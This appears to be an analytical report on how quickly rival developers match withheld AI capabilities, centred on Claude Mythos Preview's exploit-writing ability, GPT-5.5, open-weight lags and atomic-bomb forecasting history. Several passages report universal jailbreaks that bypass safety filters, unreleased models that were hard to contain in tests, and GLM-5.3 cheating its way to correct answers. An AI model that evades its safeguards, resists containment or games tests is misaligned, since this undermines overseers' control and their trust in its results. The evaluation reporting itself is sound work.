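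OpenAI's lead was longer than those 130 days, because the method worked before the product went on sale. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q\*, which could solve school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 it linked that project to the one that became o1. DeepSeek's preview came about a year after the first report. But a system that solved simple school problems was not yet o1, so OpenAI's exclusive period was probably between two months and a year.

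It is also unclear how independently DeepSeek matched OpenAI. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek could not have copied reasoning that customers never saw.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of how well it could turn software flaws into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

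Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every large AI developer was pursuing the same improvements, so a rival could match the hacking ability without aiming for it or even knowing that Anthropic had it. Differential cryptanalysis, by contrast, stayed secret for well over a decade partly because few outsiders had the specialized experience to find it.

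Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos model internally from February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), and some partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it publicly on April 7. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that OpenAI was by then finalizing a similar model, which it also planned to give only to selected companies.

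Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on April 30. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the institute's 95 puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. On the hardest ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4 percent.

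AISI also tests models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending the network, so the test shows only what the models could do to a poorly protected target.

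Anthropic had expected rivals to take at least six months to catch up, but a matching result was published 23 days after the announcement and 65 days after the first internal use. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

However, the match was with an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

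| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to separate two models reliably. If both had the same success rate on the 32-step attack, a little under half, luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 about a quarter of the time. ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, shows a much clearer difference. Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

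Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI says some of the older tests were too easy to distinguish the two models, which helps explain why many people thought they were equal.

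Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so the trend would reach its level in about November 2026. A strong rival may also be ahead of the trend, so the exclusive period could be shorter than seven months. If OpenAI's later models stayed three months ahead of the trend, one of them would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview in about August, after four months. This is a rough inference from two uncertain estimates whose intervals overlap.

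### Could smaller models already do it?

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had little to withhold. Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that even a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if the user gave it more help.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, makes the most detailed case for this view. Fort works for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained this flaw and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

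A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this test with six models, three times each. Only one correctly identified the repaired code as safe every time, and three never did. Those three strongly tended to report a flaw whether or not one existed, which makes their success in the first test less impressive. Most of the eight models in that test also correctly calculated how much room the program had left for the attacker's data, so their answers were not pure guesses.

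Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, ran a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and let each model try eight times. No model reliably found either flaw. When Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, the three models from large American developers identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, but one of them, Google's Gemini, missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

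Other testers had more success with the same models. Vidoc Security reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and that Opus also reproduced the OpenBSD one, at a cost of less than $30 per file scanned. Both models only partly reproduced Anthropic's findings in two other programs. The companies presumably got different results on OpenBSD because they set up their searches differently.

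Eight failed attempts are also weak evidence of what a model could find in a thousand runs, which Anthropic did with Mythos Preview on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. A model that finds a flaw in 5 percent of its attempts has a 66 percent chance of missing it eight times in a row. But all these testers already knew that a flaw existed and which file it was in, while Anthropic had to search without that knowledge. The tests therefore measure how easily others could repeat a result after learning of it.

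The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on its code when Mythos Preview examined it and found one minor flaw. This is better evidence because nobody knew beforehand which flaws the code contained. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at this. Its advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

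The full FreeBSD attack needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. AISLE told the smaller models about the limit and asked how they would get around it. None proposed this solution, and AISLE did not test the alternatives they suggested. Fort agrees that Mythos Preview stood out at this sort of engineering, though he expects the gap to narrow if the smaller models get tools.

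| What Mythos Preview could do | First known match | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a flaw in code that someone has singled out | Models already on sale | None |
| Complete the 32-step attack as often as the early version | GPT-5.5, by April 30 | At most 65 days from first internal use |
| Write exploits as well as the April version | None by Epoch AI's review of June 11 | At least 65 days from the announcement |

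### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic initially chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but the US government soon became involved. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organizations access. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to wait. The Decoder mentions critics who suspected that the company lacked the computers to serve the model to everyone. Capacity was evidently tight in June, when Anthropic planned to include the general-use version, Claude Fable 5, in its subscriptions for only two weeks. However, that doesn't show why Anthropic held back the earlier model in April.

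Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 63 days after the April announcement. Besides the filters on hacking and biology, Anthropic added one to stop competitors from distilling the model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past all the filters, and found none. AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test.

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed the filters on the public version of GPT-5.5 for every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a technical problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Skilled attackers may therefore have been able to use the model's hacking abilities from April, while most customers could not use them at all.

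Then, in mid-June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, and that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 at the start of July. Bove (2026) says the suspension lasted two weeks, while Sobhan says it lasted about three.

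The order shows that a developer's decision to release a model may not be final. It worked because customers reach the model through Anthropic's own service, and it could not have affected copies on other people's computers.

In October, Anthropic opened a program with three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify. Six months after the announcement, it was still withholding the unfiltered ability from the public.

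### Moonshot removes some of the hacking skill

A follower that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters or vetting. According to AISI, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can never withdraw it after release. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, instead tried to make its new model worse at hacking before publishing it.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. During development, the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily with training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

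It then compared the filtered model with a version trained on all the data. In each task, the model received a program with a recently published flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0 percent.

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker can make up much of the difference by trying again. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the filtered model would need four or five attempts to do as well as the unfiltered model did in three. Some tasks are surely harder than others, and more attempts may not help with those. Users with the weights could also train the model on hacking material.

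According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that exceed the best existing hacking ability, rather than remove the skill completely. It says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, a follower's open release always comes after a leader's release, but the interval can be short. Because the closed models' hacking skills are behind filters and anyone can modify an open model, a release that follows the rule could still give ordinary users an ability that they couldn't previously get.

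The filtering can delay general availability but not the first match, because Moonshot has the stronger version too. The model also has nearly three trillion parameters, so many people who download it will lack the computers to run it.

In October, China's government proposed controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict the export of tools that use AI to find software flaws.

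### Capabilities still withheld in December 2026

Mills reported in November that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic have been hard to contain or control in the companies' own tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Rivals of a developer that holds back a model have less to work with than DeepSeek had in 2024. They cannot query the model, train on its answers or read a paper about it, so they have to rely on their own research, gossip and hiring people who have used it. In this respect, withheld models resemble the industrial processes that firms keep inside their plants, and they may stay exclusive for longer than models on sale.

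Nobody outside the companies can measure how long a withheld capability goes unmatched. The public learned that GPT-5.5 had matched an early Mythos Preview because AISI could test both. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unreleased model with the same new ability, one company has already matched the other, and neither may know.

In another ongoing case, US officials urged organizations in the week of November 30 to speed up replacing the encryption that now protects ordinary communications, because of unpublished discoveries about it. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the results on newer forms of encryption that Anthropic published that week.

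GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography secret for 27 years because nobody needed a warning about it. Here the officials had to say something, since organizations won't replace working encryption without a reason. But other codebreakers can infer from the warning that there is something to find, and unlike the academics of the 1970s, they can use AI models to look for it. Some may already have found it, since an intelligence agency that made the same discovery ten years ago would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

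## Measured lags between leading and following AI models

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about two to seven months behind, depending on the test. These figures measure how quickly followers catch up with models already on sale, so they need several corrections before they can be used as evidence about withholding.

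### From test scores to months

To measure a capability lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, look for an earlier closed model that did equally well, and count the days between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. If it performs as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, its lag is 131 days.

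Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so testers need a rule for what counts as equal. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, the leading closed model in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which led that November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if roughly equalling GPT-5 is enough, and five months behind if the closed model has to score at least as high. The rule matters most after a large jump in scores like Mythos Preview's, because an open model can then score far above one leader and far below the next.

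The scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4, below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. A lag estimated from a single model is therefore very rough, and an average over several models is more reliable.

### Lags in hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

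GLM-5.2 kept up at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so the result is least certain for expert skills, which matter most.

The lag was longer on AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get even as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

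There is reason to expect a longer lag on long attacks, because a small difference on narrow tasks can become a large one over a whole attack. A model that completes each step 98 percent of the time would finish all 32 steps in 52 percent of its attempts, while one that completes each step 95 percent of the time would finish in 19 percent.

The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, and found it well behind the leaders (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The leading models reached the most serious level of control on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi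 K3 on none. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders.

The two institutes did not convert these results into months, and the lag would depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 100 days before Kimi K3, so that was the lag if one success is enough. Kimi K3 had not caught up on the test of taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine.

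Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, closed models reached that level in January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

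### Lags in general ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An open model's lag is the number of days from when a closed model on sale first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

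The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so lags measured at release are shorter than what users of open models typically experience. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. If a new best open model came out every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag over time would be 114 days.

| Tester | What was tested | Open-weight model | Closed model it equalled | Lag at release |
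|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | Leaders of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
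| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking has narrowed since 2025. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before, though three eras allow only two comparisons. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor.

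### Why the figures disagree

A test can no longer measure a lag once every good model scores close to 100 percent. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on a set of high school competition problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0. By that test alone, an open model had caught up within ten weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, but on ExploitBench in the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2. An index that includes tests that are too easy will make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

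Following models also lag more in some skills than in others. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which put it four months behind. In overall ability, CAISI judged it equal only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. Epoch AI found the opposite for GLM-5.3, with a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, so neither lag is always longer.

Developers' choices can widen these differences. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi's short lag in general ability does not indicate when hackers will get a comparable tool.

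### Has an open-weight model equalled Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 has reached the Mythos class on one test, CyberGym, which measures how well a model can find known software flaws. It scored 84.5 percent, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026).

GLM-5.3 has also come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, slightly below the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The testers may have set up the models differently, and the gap is about as large as the one between the two official scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4 and 24 percent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with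 Z.ai and had predicted such a model when it restricted its own, but Z.ai's scores support their claim.

Epoch AI's combined index still ranks GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. On longer attacks, the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) overstates GLM-5.3's performance in saying that it crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

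Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 171 days after Anthropic first used it internally. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for another two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues still got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The skill at which GLM-5.3 matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview therefore became generally available about six months after Mythos Preview's first internal use, while Anthropic was still vetting users of its unfiltered version.

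By December, the closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

### Applying the lags to withheld models

Another closed developer is usually the first to match a closed model. GPT-5.5 matched an early Mythos Preview on some tests within 65 days of Mythos Preview's first internal use, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 took 171 days. The lag of open-weight models therefore overestimates how long a developer has a capability to itself, though it is a reasonable guide to when that capability becomes generally available.

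A lag between release dates also leaves out the time each developer had a working model before releasing it. The lag between working versions is the release lag plus the leader's time in private minus the follower's. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it. OpenAI may have had an early form of o1's method for ten months. Followers' private periods are mostly unknown and presumably shorter, since a company that is behind has less reason to wait. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI thinks the true general lag may exceed four months because closed developers keep advanced models unpublished. If a leader withholds a model for six months, this correction could be larger than the measured lag.

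Followers can also distill a leader's public model by training on its answers. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports training a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead put the same starting model through trial-and-error training. However, DeepSeek could copy R1's full reasoning, unlike anyone trying to distill o1.

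Distillation mostly transfers the skills that appear in the answers a model is trained on. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but improved little on tasks those answers did not cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. This is plausible because filters on the public versions of leading models block many hacking requests, leaving few good examples for a following model to learn from.

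Nobody has measured how much longer the lag would be if followers could not train on leading models' answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this practice, called distillation, cuts the computation a follower needs to about a third. If so, a follower that lost it would need about three to five extra months to make up the difference, assuming computing requirements keep falling and available computing keeps growing at recent rates.

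Withholding a model may add less time for skills that a follower can practice on its own. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can learn from its own attempts. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, after the practice Axios describes. Anthropic's access limits and its filter against distillation made Mythos-class models harder to copy during those months. GLM-5.3 may have learned general skills from other public models, so this is only partial evidence that withholding adds little time.

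Benchmarks can also make followers look better than they are. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and that of the later Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on unpublished programming tasks, which no developer could have trained on, and found it well below Opus 4.6. The lag was therefore more than four months, rather than two or less. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On CAISI's harder private test, they scored 42 and 61 percent.

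A model may also pass a test without having the skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this problem in Irregular's tests. The opposite error is probably smaller. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

Many people who download a model can't run it. Maier gives Kimi K3 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the format CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, far more than a home computer has. This lengthens the lag for individuals who want a private copy, but not by much for anyone who can rent computing power. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its network attack test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. *AI can turn public security fixes into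 working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more serious test, in which GLM-5.3 used $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page in Firefox.

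## Forecasts of how long a lead would last, and an estimate for AI

Holders of a technical lead have often expected it to last longer than it did. Most American forecasts put the first Soviet atomic bomb at least a year too late. In April 2026, Anthropic predicted that rivals would take at least six months to release a model like Mythos Preview, but one of them matched it on some tests in less than a month. If a leading laboratory withholds an AI capability today, a reasonable median estimate is that another laboratory will match it after about six and a half months, and an open-weight model after about ten.

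### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, ending a US monopoly of four years and six weeks.

The earliest forecast was one of the most accurate. In June 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, sent a report to the Secretary of War. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) said that after a first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The scientists also expected an arms race to begin in earnest by the morning after the demonstration, and Stalin ordered a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima.

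General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer lead. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three estimates that Groves gave within three months in 1945, along with estimates from several physicists. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) collects the intelligence agencies' estimates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
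|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948–1949 | Up to a year too early |
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952–1955 | 3–6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves, if the Soviets worked in secret | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11–16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
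| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew, as few others did, that the United States and its allies had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also thought the hard part was building the industry to process it, and that the war had left the Soviet Union too poor to do so. Shortages of uranium and industry did slow the Soviet project most, but Groves did not expect Stalin to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else in a ruined country. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that over 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

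American intelligence analysts made the same mistake about uranium, despite evidence against it. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, several times what the United States made in a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore.

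The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small test reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts put the earliest possible Soviet test at January 1950. Steury considers American experience a poor guide, partly because it does not account for espionage or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. But this stage took the Soviets almost exactly as long as it had taken the Americans. They had started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later. With the correct starting date, the analysts' method would have predicted July 1949.

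But the analysts treated this date as a worst case, and their official forecast grew more precise and less accurate over time. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 the most probable. The analysts repeated the forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

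Forecasts differed partly because "having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, testing one or having a stockpile. Even the Franck Report's summary is ambiguous in this way, since it says only that other countries may have nuclear bombs within ten years. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948, without noticing that the date had moved. The size of an error also depends on who measures it. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director told Congress after the Soviet test that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months". That is roughly true of the agency's mid-1950 date, but not of the date it had called most probable.

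### How much time espionage saved

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on thousands of pages, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of that bomb.

| Source | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | 1–2 years, from the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone |
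| US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months |
| Holloway | Months or even years |
| The historian Richard Rhodes | 2 years |

Dean's figure comes from the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's from its *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), and Holloway's from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites Rhodes and gives one to two years as the usual estimate.

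Without spies, the Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. British intelligence's forecast falls within that range, and those of Szilard, Bethe and Seitz are close to it. These forecasters may have judged Soviet science and industry fairly well and gone wrong mainly because they didn't know about the spying.

But Rhodes's estimate of one to two years could be too high. It rests mostly on the Soviets learning in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, rather than in August 1945, when the United States published this. According to Ord, the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists in 1943, so the early news gave a small laboratory two more years to work on the idea, which helped much less than two more years of the later crash program would have. The Soviets also had trouble producing plutonium and had to shut down a reactor for a year. A finished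 bomb design would not have saved them much time while they waited for plutonium.

Efforts to keep secrets sometimes also revealed information. The Soviets realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of leading physicists had stopped appearing in journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned by mistake that a working reactor can poison itself, and the second left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

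### Six to eighteen months for Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with capabilities like Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

Whether Graham was right depends on what counts as similar powers. GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests within 23 days. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in August, after about four months. On September 29, eight days before Graham's range began, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that comparable models had arrived.

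By a stricter standard, the forecast may have been correct. GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The first rival clearly at least as good at long attacks was probably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved a harder simulated network than Mythos Preview had. It had been released by October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on Epoch AI's general index. Its release therefore came at most six and a half months after the forecast.

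Outsiders expected a similar delay. In the same week as Graham's forecast, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* said open models usually take six to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory can do. GLM-5.3's weights came out about six months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, which is the short end of that range.

### Are the holders of a lead biased?

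Two cases are too few to establish a bias. If forecasters were equally likely to guess too long or too short, both guesses would be too long a quarter of the time. The many wrong forecasts of the Soviet bomb add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because most of the forecasters lacked the same facts about uranium and spies. People also remember this episode because the forecasts failed. Gordin notes that the United States correctly forecast China's first nuclear test, announcing it a few weeks in advance.

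Other forecasters expected a Soviet bomb too early. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, first expected to have one in 1947, so the 1949 test came two years later than the Soviets had planned. In December 1945, the American senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the Soviets might need only two years.

Forecasters' motives may affect their estimates as much as their knowledge does. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), the Air Force was the only American institution to get the date right. But Gordin explains that the Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, had reason to favor an early date, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favored a late one. In April, Anthropic had reasons to favor either a long or a short estimate of its lead. A long lead would flatter the company, but a short one would better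 help Graham persuade security teams to hurry.

The two cases show specific ways a holder's forecast can go wrong. Holders know every difficulty they overcame and may assume that a rival will find each one just as hard. They also can't see how much progress a rival has already made. OpenAI, for example, was finalizing a model similar to Mythos Preview on the day Graham spoke. A holder's forecast is therefore more useful if it specifies the test a rival has to pass and allows for the possibility that the rival started long ago.

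### Choosing among the base rates

A forecast for AI can instead start from how long comparable leads have lasted. The table lists the base rates from all the kinds of evidence covered so far. The last column shows how much weight each one gets in estimating when another leading laboratory will match a withheld AI capability.

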